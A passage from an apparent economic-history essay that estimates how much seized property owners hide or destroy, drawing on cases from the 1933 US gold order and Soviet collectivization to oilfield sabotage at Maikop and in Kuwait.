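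On their reasoning, the hidden coin was worth between $144 million and $287 million, or about 215 to 430 tonnes of gold at $20.67 an ounce. Calculating h would also require the total that people held when the order came. Henderson illustrates the point with an imaginary case in which a fifth of the gold goes missing, but he had to explain that he had made the number up after one reader took it for the real share.

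The American figure probably reflects weak enforcement more than good hiding places. The government did not search people's homes, and it prosecuted few of them. Owners also had more reason to keep their gold after January 1934, when the government raised the price to $35 an ounce. Anyone who had obeyed the order in full missed a gain of 69%.

Gold in a bank was harder to hide than coins kept at home, because the bank knew who owned it. Frederick Barber Campbell, a New York lawyer, had more than 5,000 ounces at Chase National Bank when the order came. He asked for it back, the bank refused, and prosecutors charged him with failing to report it. A judge threw out part of the case on a technicality, but the government still got the gold.

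### Gold the Soviet state drew out with food

In the early 1930s the Soviet state wanted gold to pay for imported machinery, and many citizens still had coins and jewellery from before the revolution. The political police first arrested people who seemed likely to have gold, such as former traders, jewellers and dentists, and kept them in harsh conditions until they or their relatives gave it up. Arrest can reveal a hoard that a house search would miss, because it puts pressure on the person who knows where the hoard is. It fails when the prisoner has nothing, and the police could not always tell which prisoners had nothing.

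A chain of state shops called Torgsin got much more. The shops first served foreigners, but from 1931 Soviet citizens could also use them if they paid in gold, silver or foreign currency. In *Stalin's Quest for Gold* (2021), the historian Elena Osokina estimates that people brought in almost 100 tonnes of pure gold before the shops closed in early 1936. About 45 tonnes came in 1933, the worst year of the famine. That year people bought mostly food, above all cheap rye flour. Osokina also estimates that the valuables Torgsin took in covered about a fifth of what the country spent on industrial imports from 1932 to 1935.

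People dug up their own coins and brought them to Torgsin, so the state saved the cost of searching and got hoards it could not have found otherwise. Need can therefore make people give up even perfectly hidden wealth. A family that buries ten coins and exchanges seven for flour during a hungry winter has kept only three from the state, even if nobody searches its garden.

This was trade only in a narrow sense, because the state set both the price it paid for gold and the price it charged for flour, and its own grain seizures had helped cause the hunger. Police informers watched the shops, and the police arrested some customers after they had paid, hoping to find the rest of their gold.

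Nobody knows how much gold people held when the shops opened, so Osokina's figures don't give a value for h. They do show that h can fall a long way in a year or two without any improvement in searching. How long h stays high depends partly on whether owners can live without the hidden asset. A rich family with other food could keep its gold through the famine but a poor one could not, so estimating h from rich families would badly overstate how much poor ones could protect.

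### Cheaper ways of looking

Many assets have stayed hidden only because looking for them cost more than they were worth. French homeowners have to declare a swimming pool because it raises the taxable value of the house, but tax inspectors could not practically check every garden. In October 2021 the tax authority began testing software in nine of the country's departments. The software identifies pools in aerial photographs that the state already takes for mapping and compares them with tax and land records. An official checks apparent mismatches before the authority contacts the owner.

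By August 2022 the trial had found 20,356 undeclared pools and brought in about €10 million, or roughly €490 a pool. The authority then extended the system to the rest of mainland France and forecast it would bring in close to €40 million in 2023. Press reports in 2022 put the error rate of early versions at about 30%. The software mistook solar panels, among other things, for pools.

In the formula, the software reduces both h and K. Before it existed, a seizer could lower h only by paying for more inspectors. Now the main cost is building the system, and checking each extra garden adds little. The same approach should work for anything in the open with a recognisable shape, such as a barn or a house extension, but it can't find coins buried under the barn floor. The trial also doesn't show how well people can hide a pool if they try, because most of these owners had only left a form blank.

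Bitcoin's records are public, so anyone can see how much each address holds and where its coins have gone. But the records don't name the owners, so a person can hide that they own a fortune. Only someone with the private key, a long secret number, can move the coins.

In October 2025 American prosecutors asked a court to award the government about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion. They said the coins were the proceeds of fraud by Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, whom they accused of running scam compounds with forced labour. The Justice Department called it the largest forfeiture action in its history. According to the complaint, Chen had kept the coins in private wallets and held the keys himself, but the government already had custody of them.

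The government did not explain in the complaint how it had got control of the coins. Blockchain analysts matched them to a hoard that had left a mining business called LuBian in December 2020, apparently after someone exploited weak keys that its software had generated. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency later alleged that American government hackers had taken them. If weak keys were the cause, the case is little guide to how safe coins are when their owners have strong keys. It would instead illustrate that a secret is harder to keep when more people know it if an insider gave the keys away.

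Whatever the method, the case proves that a state can take control of a very large bitcoin fortune without entering the owner's home, though not that it can do so at will. A good key is equally hard to guess whatever the price of bitcoin, so a seizer who cannot get the key from a person may be able to see billions of dollars on a public ledger but never spend them.

### Where estimates of h go wrong

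Owners sometimes hide things so well that they lose them. When a Dutch fleet attacked English ships in the Medway in June 1667, the naval official Samuel Pepys sent his wife and father to the country to bury his gold. He came back for it in October and had trouble finding the place. The bags had rotted and the coins had scattered, and after sifting the soil that night and the next morning he was still 20 or 30 pieces short. James Howells, a Welsh computer engineer, suffered a larger loss in 2013 when he threw away a hard drive that held the key to about 8,000 bitcoin. In 2025 a judge rejected his attempt to make the local council let him dig for it in a landfill.

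A loss of this kind reduces how much concealment protects, but it does not change h, which measures only what the seizer fails to find. If owners hide 30 out of 100 and can later recover only 20, the seizer is short by 30 but the owners have saved only 20. The missing 10 has the same effect as destruction, except that nobody intended the loss and the owners got no salvage value. Telling fewer people about a hidden asset reduces the risk from informers but increases the risk of accidental loss, since one death may be enough to lose the asset.

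The other common error is to judge concealment from discovered hoards. Police files describe owners who were caught, and archaeologists mostly dig up hoards whose owners never came back. A family that buried its silver and dug it up once the soldiers had gone usually left no evidence. The known cases therefore make hiding look more dangerous than it was.

Repeated searches can help correct this. Suppose soldiers search a district and find 60 hoards, then search it again just as thoroughly and find 30 more. If every hoard is equally easy to find, each search finds half of the hoards still there, which implies that the district originally had 120 and that 30 remain. If the hoards are of similar value, h is 30 out of 120, or 0.25. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a stream.

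But some hoards are harder to find than others, which can make the estimate much too low. If the same district also had 100 hoards buried too deep for either search to reach, the soldiers would still find 60 and then 30, and the calculation would still give 0.25. But 130 of the 220 hoards would remain in the ground, so the true h would be 0.59.

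## Livestock slaughter under collectivization

Cattle are hard to hide and slow to move, but an owner can kill a cow in a few minutes. Peasants killed livestock on a huge scale when communist governments collectivized farming, merging private holdings into large farms that pooled land, animals and tools under state control. The Soviet Union began its mass drive in the winter of 1929–30, and China followed in 1955. The two countries' records are the best evidence on d, the share of the property within the seizer's reach that owners destroy. They must be interpreted carefully because herds also shrink for reasons outside the owners' control.

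### The owner's choice

Suppose an ox is worth 100 alive, because of the years of ploughing it will do, and has a salvage value of 60 as meat and hide. The collective farm offers 40 in compensation. The owner gets 20 more by killing the ox than by handing it over, so he kills it unless he expects a penalty of more than 20. Killing it destroys 40 of value, the difference between its worth alive and its salvage value.

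Real offers could be much lower. *The Years of Hunger* (Davies and Wheatcroft, 2004) reports that cattle in the North Caucasus sold for 250–400 roubles per 100 kilograms on the open market in August 1932, while state collectors paid at most 25. At those prices the owner in the example would get about 5 for his ox instead of 40, and it would take a penalty of about 55 to make him hand it over.

A Soviet decree of January 1930 threatened kulaks, the peasants whom the state classed as rich, with confiscation and prison if they slaughtered their stock. From November, anyone slaughtering an animal outside official premises needed permission from the village soviet. But a penalty deters an owner less if he is unlikely to be caught. If the authorities catch one slaughterer in ten, the penalty must exceed 200, the value of two live oxen, to outweigh a gain of 20.

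A ban can also increase the loss without stopping the killing. In May 1932 Valerian Kuibyshev, the head of state planning, told officials that where slaughter was in a household's economic interest, "no bans could in the last resort prevent" it. He complained that illegal slaughter wasted the leather and by-products. The government lifted the restrictions that same month. Suppose the owner in the example can't sell the hide, so his dead ox is worth only 50. He still gets more by killing it than the 40 on offer, but the slaughter now destroys 50 of value instead of 40.

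Paying more would have worked better, because the collective could have obtained an ox worth 100 for 61. But someone would have had to fund the payments, and a government that pays that much for every animal is close to simply buying them.

### Soviet herds from 1928 to 1933

| July | Cattle (millions) | Horses | Pigs | Sheep and goats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 70.5 | 33.4 | 26.0 | 147 |
| 1929 | 68.1 | 34.0 | 20.9 | 147.2 |
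| 1930 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 13.6 | 108.8 |
| 1931 | 47.9 | 26.2 | 14.4 | 77.7 |
| 1932 | 40.7 | 19.6 | 11.6 | 52.1 |
| 1933 | 38.4 | 16.6 | 12.1 | 50.2 |

Davies and Wheatcroft give the 1928 figure for cattle and all the figures from 1930 on. The other 1928 figures follow from the percentage falls they report. The 1929 figures are those Stalin gave to a party congress in January 1934, when he first admitted the extent of the losses.

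The series do not agree exactly. Stalin gave the number of cattle in 1933 as 38.6 million, and the annual falls in Davies and Wheatcroft imply about 35 million horses and 20 million pigs in 1929. Counts made in January are lower than those made in July, because owners thin their herds in autumn and most calves are born in spring. These differences are small compared with the losses. In five years the country lost about 45% of its cattle, half its horses, more than half its pigs and two thirds of its sheep and goats. Cattle numbers did not return to their 1914 level until about 1958.

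The surviving animals were also thinner. The average weight of grown cattle that the state collected for slaughter fell from 335 kilograms in 1927/28 to 223 in 1932, and that of pigs fell from 111 kilograms to 55. The value of the herd to those seizing it therefore fell further than the number of animals.

### Slaughter, fodder and neglect

Only part of this loss belongs in d. Owners killed many animals to keep them from the collectives, but others starved, died in the collectives' barns, or went to the state as meat.

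In January 1931 the political police reported that peasants were illegally slaughtering large numbers of animals because they expected the state to confiscate them. Herd figures suggest that the same had happened on a larger scale a year earlier. Between July 1929 and July 1930, which covers the first collectivization drive, the country lost 15.6 million cattle, more than half of the total it would lose by 1933.

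Horse losses came later. Less than a quarter of the horses lost between 1929 and 1933 were gone by July 1930, and losses were heaviest in 1931–32. Differences in salvage value probably explain much of the delay, since most Russians and Ukrainians did not eat horse meat and an owner who killed his horse got little more than a hide.

The horses died mainly from a shortage of fodder. The grain available for feeding animals fell from 23.3 million tons in 1927/28 to 10–12 million in 1932, as the state took more grain out of the villages and harvests failed. The shortage also hurt cattle and pigs. The number of pigs had already fallen by about a fifth between 1928 and 1929, before the mass collectivization drive began but after the state had started to use force to collect grain.

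Lack of fodder can lead owners to slaughter an animal even if nobody is trying to seize it. If feeding the ox through a bad winter costs 50, and it is worth only 50 alive after that cost, the owner does better to kill it for 60. A state that seizes grain can therefore cause owners to destroy livestock it has not tried to take.

Neglect killed many of the animals the state seized. A police report of February 1932 described collective herds without enough feed or water, with some animals wandering outdoors at 30 degrees below zero. At the state farms of one pig-breeding trust, more than 59% of the adult pigs died in the first eleven months of 1931. *The Agrarian "Strike" of 1932-33* (Penner 1998) cites a German consul in Kiev who said that work brigades picked out the best horses, worked them to exhaustion and then took others. Brigades had less reason than an owner to keep a horse healthy,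 because they could replace it. These deaths do not belong in d, because the state already had the animals.

Animals that the state collected as meat shouldn't be counted among those kept from it either. The state collected 62% more livestock by weight in 1931 than in 1930. Officials could not take a few kilograms of meat from a living cow, so they often had to take a household's only cow, and "the last cow" became a standard complaint.

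In the second half of 1931 the free-market price of beef in the towns fell by 16%. It rose by 82% in the same months of 1930 and by 32% in those of 1932. Davies and Wheatcroft take the fall as a sign of heavy slaughter. The fall also meant that owners who killed their animals when everyone else did got less for the meat. Owners who expected their neighbours to slaughter therefore had a reason to do it first, which may help to explain how quickly the slaughter spread.

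### Whether the slaughter was resistance

Historians disagree about how much of this to call resistance. Lynne Viola, in her work on peasant revolts under Stalin, treats the slaughter as part of a wide rebellion that also included riots, arson and attacks on officials. Mark Tauger thinks historians have exaggerated resistance, and that most peasants adapted to the collectives and tried to make them work. Stephan Merl puts more weight on bad policy. In Penner's summary, Merl argues that the state took 45–46% of the 1931 grain harvest in Ukraine and the North Caucasus, mostly by cutting into the horses' fodder, and so undermined farming.

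The timing of the losses supports both sides, but for different years. The sudden loss of cattle in 1929–30 is hard to explain unless owners were reacting to collectivization. The loss of horses in 1931–32 fits Merl's account much better. Penner, who is sympathetic to the idea of peasant resistance, also divides the losses in the North Caucasus this way, attributing the first fall to farmers' response to collectivization and that of 1931–32 to meat collections and the shortage of grain.

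Regional figures don't help much to separate the two explanations. Between 1928 and 1933, cattle numbers fell by about half in Ukraine, the North Caucasus and Siberia, but by less than a quarter in regions that normally brought in grain from elsewhere. The state collectivized the grain regions first and also took the most grain from them, so the difference fits either explanation.

A count of dead animals also does not show why their owners killed them. An owner who wants to hurt the collective and one who only prefers 60 to 40 both leave it without an ox. Some owners had a third motive, because keeping a second cow could get a family classed as kulaks and deported. For an assessor, the motive matters mainly because it affects what would stop the slaughter. Better compensation would stop the owner who prefers 60 to 40, but perhaps not the one who wants to hurt the collective.

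### China, 1955–57

China's collectivization gives a cleaner estimate of what owners do when they are about to lose their animals, because it involved much less violence and preceded the great famine. *There Will Be Killing* (Chen and Lan, 2017) studies draught animals in 1,600 counties, using yearly counts collected largely from declassified government files.

Before 1955 many Chinese peasants belonged to small cooperatives that paid rent for the use of their animals. A draught animal brought its owner about 40 yuan a year, almost half of what an able-bodied man earned. The new collectives abolished the rent. Owners had to sell their animals to the collective at a low price, which it was supposed to pay in instalments over three to five years. Many were offered a first payment of a third or a fifth of that price and had good reason to doubt that the rest would come.

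Chen and Lan compared the 569 counties that started collectivization in 1955 with the other 1,031, which started in 1956. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group's herds with the change in the other's over the same period. A before-and-after comparison alone would not isolate the effect of collectivization, because floods, disease or changes in the economy might have altered the herds anyway. Suppose herds shrink by 2% in the counties that have started and grow by 3% in those that have not. If herds in the first group would otherwise have grown by 3% as well, collectivization has reduced their growth by 5 percentage points.

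On average, herds were 4–5% smaller after a county started collectivizing than they would otherwise have been. This understates the total loss, because herds kept shrinking as collectivization spread from village to village. Chen and Lan therefore also looked at growth rates, which dropped by about seven percentage points in the first year and eight in the second. Together, these drops imply a loss of 12–15%, or 7.4–9.5 million animals. The recorded fall from 1954 was only 3.6 million, and the rest of the estimate is growth they think would have happened without collectivization.

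Several checks support the result:

- Herds in the two groups of counties had followed similar trends before collectivization, which makes it more likely that they would have continued to do so.
- Collectivization had no apparent effect on rural population or the area of arable land, as one would expect if the method was picking up a real effect on animals and not some general difference between the counties.
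- Tractors had not replaced the animals. In 1957 machines tilled only 2.4% of the land, and the losses were about as large in provinces with few machines as in those with more.
- When Chen and Lan kept only the first year of collectivization in each county, they still found a loss of about 5%. Overwork in the collectives would have taken longer to kill so many.
- The trade in cowhides rose sharply in the same years, which is what slaughter would produce. If owners had merely hidden their animals from the count, there would have been no extra hides.

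As the theory predicts, losses were also larger in bigger collectives. An average collective had about 250 households, so a former owner could expect roughly 1/250 of what his ox produced. Doubling the collective's size halved that share and added about two percentage points to the loss. Losses were also larger, again as predicted, in counties with more "middle peasants", who had farmed their own land and kept their own animals through the earlier land reform, and so had more to lose.

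The weakest part of the study is the estimate for the second year. All 1,600 counties had started by the end of 1956, leaving no untouched group for comparison, so the total depends heavily on the assumption that herds would have kept growing at the earlier rate. Many counties also started in the same winter, some before the year-end count and some after, so the early and late groups were often only a few months apart. The counties that started later were mostly in the south, which the communists had conquered later. The two groups' similar earlier trends make this less worrying, but they can't rule out some other difference that began to matter only in 1955.

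The Chinese government, like the Soviet one, banned the slaughter of draught animals without much success. Owners could say that an animal had been old or sick, and the official guidance was that offenders should be "seriously criticized and educated". The government also cut the price it paid for beef cattle and hides in 1955 and 1956. In the example, this would lower the 60 that the owner gets for a dead ox, and he would hand the ox over if that amount fell below 40. A family can still eat the meat whatever the state pays for it, which limits the effect of price cuts.

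Grain output fell by about 7%. Although owners destroyed a good deal of the livestock, the loss of animals accounted for only about one percentage point of this fall. About five points came from lower productivity after the collectives took over the farms, probably because people worked less hard in large collectives and managers made mistakes.

A figure of 12–15% is a better guide to d than the Soviet total of around half, at least for working animals whose owners have little warning and face little violence. It would probably be too low for pigs or sheep, which people keep mainly to eat.

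### Herders in Kazakhstan and Mongolia

Kazakhstan lost more of its livestock than any other Soviet region. Many Kazakhs were nomads who lived off their herds on land too dry for reliable farming. The state forced them into collectives and permanent settlements, and in some places officials took all of a household's animals, even the hens. It also demanded meat from the herders and grain from the nearby farmers who had supplied them with bread. By July 1933, according to Davies and Wheatcroft, the number of cattle had fallen by 77% since 1928, and the number of sheep and goats by 89%. The number of camels fell from just over a million in 1930 to 73,000.

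Turar Ryskulov, an official, calculated that the herds shrank by 4.14 million animals between February 1931 and February 1932, while the collection agencies received only 1.5 million. Hungry people ate the rest, or the animals died. The state therefore got little more than a third of what the herders lost. Most of the remaining animals were not destroyed to keep them from the state, since a family that ate its last sheep because it had no bread would probably have done so whoever had a claim to the sheep.

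Unlike peasants with fields, herders could also leave and take their animals with them. About 200,000 Kazakhs left the Soviet Union, most for the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Their animals count towards f, but nobody knows how many survived the journey. The herds needed grass and water on the way, and Soviet border guards shot at some groups. Most herders could not escape this way. Estimates of deaths in the Kazakh famine range from about one million to one and a half million.

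In Mongolia, a separate state under strong Soviet influence, the government began forcing herders into collectives around 1930. By 1932 the country had lost about a third of its livestock, some seven million animals, as herders slaughtered them or drove them over the border, and the new collectives let others die. A large uprising broke out that spring. The Soviet leadership told the Mongolian government to retreat from the policy, and the government dissolved the collectives and let herders own and trade animals again. The herds recovered over the following years.

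Mongolia comes closest to a case where owners won, though it is hard to say how much the slaughter contributed, because the uprising also threatened the government. Livestock was almost the whole economy, so a government that lost the herds had little else to take, whereas the Soviet state had grain and industry. The owners' victory lasted only about a generation, until the government collectivized the herds in the 1950s.

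### What the Soviet state gave back

The Soviet government paused its first drive in March 1930, when Stalin published an article that blamed local officials for forcing peasants into collectives. Membership fell from more than half of all households to under a quarter by the summer. Penner points out, however, that in the areas marked for rapid collectivization, members had no legal right to leave until after the harvest. A new model charter let members keep a small plot of land, a cow and some smaller animals.

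The dead animals can't have been the only reason for the pause. Peasants were rioting in thousands of villages, and the government feared that they would not sow the spring crops. The drive resumed that autumn, and by mid-1931 more than half of all households were in collectives again. In July the government launched a campaign to build up collective herds, which led officials to take cows that the charter had let families keep.

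The evidence that losses led to concessions is stronger for 1932. A livestock census in February showed that herds were still falling fast, and the agriculture commissar, Yakov Yakovlev, blamed meat collections, lack of fodder and the forced pooling of animals. On 26 March the party's central committee condemned taking collective farmers' cows by force and declared that every collective farmer should have one. In May the government roughly halved the meat that peasants and collectives had to deliver for the rest of the year, and let those who met their quotas sell any surplus on the market.

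Letting owners keep their animals changes the choice in the example. If the owner is sure he can keep the ox, it is worth 100 to him alive, so he won't kill it for 60. He does not need to trust the government much. If he thinks there is a one-in-two chance that it will break its promise and take the ox for 40, without giving him time to slaughter it, keeping the ox is worth 70 on average, which is still more than 60. He kills it only if he puts the chance of a broken promise above two thirds.

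Owners seem to have responded. Between July 1932 and July 1933, during a famine, the number of cattle that collective farmers owned privately rose from 12.7 million to 14.9 million. Some of the increase was cattle transferred from peasants who had stayed outside the collectives, whom the state taxed heavily and whose herds kept shrinking. But by July 1934 the total number of cattle had also begun to rise.

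Peasants therefore kept some of their livestock, though they had to give the state part of the meat and milk. Collective and state farms never held much more than a third of all cattle in these years. Peasants lost most of their land, which they could not destroy as they could their animals. Private holdings fell from about 97% of the sown area in 1928 to 17% in 1933, even counting the household plots of collective farmers. The concessions on animals gave peasants little of the land back.

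The state also got grain, the product it wanted most. It collected about 11 million tons from the 1927 harvest and 18.5 million from the much smaller 1932 harvest, although it had to send about 4 million tons of the 1932 grain back to the villages. Its meat collections fell to less than half of their 1929 level, but it made up for lower output of some other products by taking a larger share. Wool production fell by about two thirds between 1928 and 1933, while state collections of wool fell by only 7%.

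The loss of animals still harmed the state considerably. Horses and oxen did most of the ploughing, and the number fit for work fell from 29.7 million in 1928 to 18.8 million in 1932. Davies and Wheatcroft estimate that even after counting new tractors, total pulling power on Soviet farms fell by almost a quarter. Late ploughing and sowing then reduced the harvest. The slaughter greatly increased the losses from collectivization, but the government was willing to accept them and could shift much of the burden to the peasants.

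### The "strike" of 1932–33

By 1932 many peasants had few animals left to kill, and instead withheld work and grain. Penner describes three forms of resistance: working slowly and badly, openly refusing to work, and acting together as whole villages to keep enough grain to live on. Stalin used the first to justify his treatment of the peasants. When the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to him about the suffering in his district, Stalin replied that the peasants were conducting an "Italian strike", a deliberate slowdown.

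The state took so much of the 1931 harvest in the North Caucasus that some collectives ran out of bread by March. Peasants there also knew that there was famine in Ukraine, and when they learned their quotas for 1932, many decided to cover their own needs first. In August Sholokhov rode out to a collective farm, expecting everyone to be harvesting, and found about fifty men and women sleeping or singing.

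The slowdown reduced the harvest, but it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown was a strike. Hungry people are weak and listless, and people who expect no pay have little reason to work hard. Penner quotes a foreign wheat expert, Andrew Cairns, who in 1932 walked along a road in the North Caucasus between a German-run farm and a Soviet state farm. He thought the German field would yield about 20 centners (2 tonnes) a hectare and the Soviet field 1 or 2 centners. The two farms had the same weather and paid the same wage, but the German one also gave its Russian workers decent hot meals. This suggests that food and management mattered at least as much as any wish to resist.

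Davies and Wheatcroft attribute more of the poor harvest to the weather than Penner does. They think bad weather did about as much harm in 1932 as in the drought year of 1931. If they are right, the strike accounts for less of the missing grain than Stalin claimed, and probably less than Penner believes.

Either way, the government responded with more force. A law of August 1932 allowed the death penalty for stealing collective grain, and in January 1933 an order barred peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus to look for food elsewhere. In Penner's account, the struggle over the harvest turned a grain shortage into a famine. The peasants had kept part of the grain from the state, and the state took much of what remained from people who needed it to survive.

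### Who went hungry

Penner estimates that between 6.7 and 8 million people died in the famine of 1932–34, while other historians' estimates for the early 1930s start at about 5.5 million. Most of the dead were peasants in the main grain regions and herders in Kazakhstan. People in the towns also ate much worse, but most still had a bread ration. Their consumption of meat and lard fell from 52 kilograms per person in 1928 to 17 in 1932. The state exported 1.6 million tons of grain from mid-1932 to mid-1933, the year of the worst hunger.

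Slaughtering a cow in 1930 could also leave a family worse off in the famine of 1933, when having milk often made the difference between life and death, especially for children. The example's value of 100 for a live animal assumes ordinary times. In a famine, a cow could be worth far more to her owner, if the state let him keep her and he could find feed for her.

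## Scorched earth and how long the damage lasts

Scorched earth is the policy of wrecking or removing whatever an advancing or succeeding enemy could use. Armies have done this for centuries. How long the damage lasts depends on what they destroy. A slaughtered ox is a permanent loss, but a flooded mine may be working again within a few years, because the ore is still underground and whoever holds the site can pump out the water and replace the machinery. Much the same is true of oil wells, railways and power stations.

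Damage to a fixed asset therefore usually delays its use instead of ending it. In that case d, the destroyed share in the net-take formula, depends on how long repairs take, how much they cost and how patient the seizer is.

### The cost of a delay

Suppose a mine yields 5 a year indefinitely, and the seizer discounts future income at 5% a year, so that 105 next year is worth 100 to him now. At that rate the mine is worth 100. If he needs three years to get it working after a flood, he misses the first three years' income and the mine is worth only 86.4 to him. The flood has cost him 13.6% of the value. In general, a delay of T years at discount rate r costs him this share:

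1 − (1 + r)^−T

A more patient seizer, with a discount rate of 1%, loses only 2.9% from the same delay, because he gives more weight to income in later decades. The formula also works for a deposit that will eventually run out, where the seizer loses none of the ore but gets all of it three years late.

If repairs cost a fifth of the mine's value, d rises by 0.2, to about 0.34 at a 5% discount rate and 0.23 at 1%. A patient seizer therefore loses much more to repairs than to the delay. If repairs would cost more than the mine will be worth once it works, he will abandon it, and d is close to 1.

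These figures assume that he keeps the mine for good. If he loses it after H years, he never gets the later income that made up most of its value, so the missing years are a larger part of what he could have had. The share lost to the delay is then:

[1 − (1 + r)^−T] / [1 − (1 + r)^−H]

The table applies this to a three-year delay.

| How long the seizer holds the mine | Share lost at 5% | Share lost at 1% |
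|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 100% | 100% |
| 5 years | 63% | 61% |
| 10 years | 35% | 31% |
| 30 years | 18% | 11% |
| For good | 13.6% | 2.9% |

A seizer who holds the mine for five years loses about three fifths of its value at either discount rate, so patience hardly helps him. For a short occupation, an assessor can mostly ignore the discount rate and compare the repair time with the time held.

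### Maikop, 1942–43

Germany was short of oil in 1942 and sent an army towards the Soviet oilfields in the Caucasus. On 1 June Hitler told his generals that he would have to end the war if he did not get the oil of Maikop and Grozny, which together produced about a tenth of Soviet oil. Hayward (2000), in *Too Little, Too Late*, describes how little oil he got.

Retreating Soviet forces had already wrecked industry in Ukraine, so the German high command expected damage and formed a repair brigade of almost 10,800 men to follow the troops. The army took Maikop on 9 August, but Soviet rearguards had wrecked hundreds of oil wells along with the storage tanks and refineries. Twelve days later an inspector reported that only two wells were fit to develop. On 8 September a specialist from the brigade estimated that regular production was at least six months away. Repair crews needed new routes to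 bring in heavy drilling equipment, and the terrain suited partisans.

The Red Army retook Maikop on 29 January 1943. Germany had held the field for less than six months and had produced only what Hayward calls "a few dribbles" there.

The specialist's estimate implies a delay of at least seven months from the day of capture. For a seizer who kept Maikop for good, a seven-month delay would cost less than 3% of the field's value at a 5% discount rate, plus repairs. Germany did not keep the field and lost practically all of that value. The estimate may well have been optimistic, and it was for regular production, not full production, but even a delay of several years would have cost a permanent holder only a modest share of the field's long-run value.

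Five weeks after the Germans left, Moscow announced that Maikop was already yielding oil, according to the Southland Times' *Oil and Coal for Soviet* (1943). The announcement gave no quantities, and the Soviet government had good reason to exaggerate. If it was broadly true, the recovery was quick partly because Soviet engineers knew the field and the damage they had done to it. The same damage can therefore delay a seizer longer than it delays the owner.

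Limited transport also accounts for part of Germany's disappointment. A German report of March 1941 warned that even if the army captured the Caucasus fields intact, it could carry only 10,000 tons of oil a month overland to Germany. On Hayward's production figures, that is about 4% of the combined output of Maikop and Grozny. German forces in the region could have used more on the spot, but the fields' booty value was still much lower than their size suggests. An assessor who blames the whole shortfall on destruction will therefore overstate d.

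### The Dutch East Indies, 1942–45

Japan went to war partly to get the oil of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Dutch and British staff wrecked many of the wells and refineries in the region before Japanese troops arrived in early 1942, but they did not have time to finish everywhere. Japan then sent much of its own oil workforce to make repairs.

According to post-war American figures, the region produced about 65 million barrels in 1940, 26 million in 1942 and 50 million in 1943. During the war, Allied experts guessed that the recovery was steeper, from 11 million barrels in 1942 to 55 million in 1943. By the post-war figures, output in 1942 and 1943 fell short of the 1940 rate by a total of about 54 million barrels, or ten months of production at that rate. Japan held the region for about three and a half years, so the wrecking deprived Japan of perhaps a quarter of what the fields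 could have produced in that time.

Japan lost much more of the oil at sea. In autumn 1943 American submarines began to concentrate on the tanker routes. Financial History (2020) reports that shipments to Japan fell from about 1.75 million barrels a month in August 1943 to 300,000 in October 1944, and had practically stopped by April 1945, though Japan still held the oilfields. A seizer who cannot ship the oil home gains little more from a working well than from a wrecked one, apart from the fuel his forces can use nearby.

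### Kuwait, 1991

Iraq seized Kuwait's oilfields in August 1990, and its soldiers wrecked them as they retreated in February 1991. According to World Oil's *Kuwait* (1991), they blew up 732 wells, about two thirds of the country's wells, and all but 80 of them caught fire. Other counts are slightly higher.

Kuwait exported its first postwar cargo of oil in July 1991, and firefighters put out the last fire on 6 November, less than seven months after they had started work in the fields. Early forecasts were more pessimistic. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Oil Fires* thought that Kuwait would need more than a year to put out the worst fires and at least as long to export any oil. He said that full exports might take five years, and that even this was optimistic.

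Output took longer to recover. Before the invasion, Kuwait produced about 2 million barrels a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Exports Oil for 1st Time Since Invasion*. The trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal reported that output had reached 290,000 barrels a day by early November 1991 (*Firefighters Homing in on Last Kuwaiti Blaze*, 1991) and 1.08 million in August 1992, including oil from a zone that Kuwait shares with Saudi Arabia (*Kuwaiti Oil Flow Tops 1 Million B/D and Heads Higher*, 1992). By about March 1993 output was back at the pre-invasion level, although only two of the three refineries and 17 of the 26 gathering stations were working again (*Kuwaiti reconstruction project unprecedented in size, complexity*, also in Oil & Gas Journal).

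The delay formula treats output as zero for T years and then full, so a gradual recovery has to be converted into an equivalent delay. If output rose in a straight line between these dates, Kuwait lost about 15 months of full production over the two years. At a 5% discount rate, that loss is about 6% of the fields' long-run value. This excludes the cost of repairs and the value of the oil that burned. At their height, the fires consumed about $100 million of crude a day. The oil minister expected that putting them all out could cost $1 billion, equal to the value of the oil burned in ten days at that rate.

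| | Maikop | Dutch East Indies | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the damage | Retreating Soviet forces | Dutch and British staff | Retreating Iraqi troops |
| Output before | With Grozny, a tenth of Soviet oil | 65 million barrels in 1940 | About 2 million barrels a day |
| Output regained | Almost none by Germany | 50 million barrels in 1943 | All of it in about two years |
| How long the repairer held the field | Under six months | About three and a half years | Indefinitely |

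Kuwait's fast recovery is a best case, because the owners were rich, the fighting was over and foreign firms were glad to help. A seizer boycotted by other countries would probably take longer to do the same work.

Kuwait also shows that owners who outlast a seizer may get their property back damaged, because a seizer who can't keep something has his own reason to destroy it. In October 1942, once Hitler accepted that his army would probably not reach the main oilfields in the Caucasus before winter, he ordered the air force to destroy them. Hayward argues that heavy raids in August or early September on Baku, which produced 80% of Soviet oil, could have set the Soviet economy back by at least several months. But by October the German bomber fleet was much weaker and the Soviet air force in the region much stronger.

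### Whether confiscation destroys its own gains

Norman Angell's argument that a conqueror cannot profit from confiscating modern wealth does not depend on anyone destroying property. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), he imagined a German army looting the Bank of England. The loss of confidence would ruin London's credit, and with it the German banks and merchants who depended on that credit, and the general responsible would lose his own savings in Germany.

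The political scientist Peter Liberman compared this kind of optimism with what occupiers actually collected. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, examines five sets of cases:

- Germany's occupation of Belgium, Luxembourg and northern France in the First World War
- the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24
- Japan's empire up to 1945
- Germany's occupation of western Europe in the Second World War
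- Soviet control of eastern Europe from 1945 to 1989

He concludes that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate.

Liberman argues that development helps an occupier, although many people had expected modern nations to be harder to exploit because they are patriotic and well organised. Development gives the occupier more means of economic pressure and better tools of repression, and it gives the population stronger reasons to cooperate. A peasant village can live for a while on what it grows, but a city needs coal, wages and food deliveries, and whoever controls these can make most people go to work.

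Liberman measures the gain from conquest by comparing the share of income an occupier extracts from the conquered country with the share it mobilises at home. If a government at war uses 60% of its own country's income and takes 30% of the conquered country's, the conquest adds half as much as an equally rich ally that mobilised 60% of its income. Liberman regards one half as a conservative estimate of what a conquered industrial country adds, compared with such an ally.

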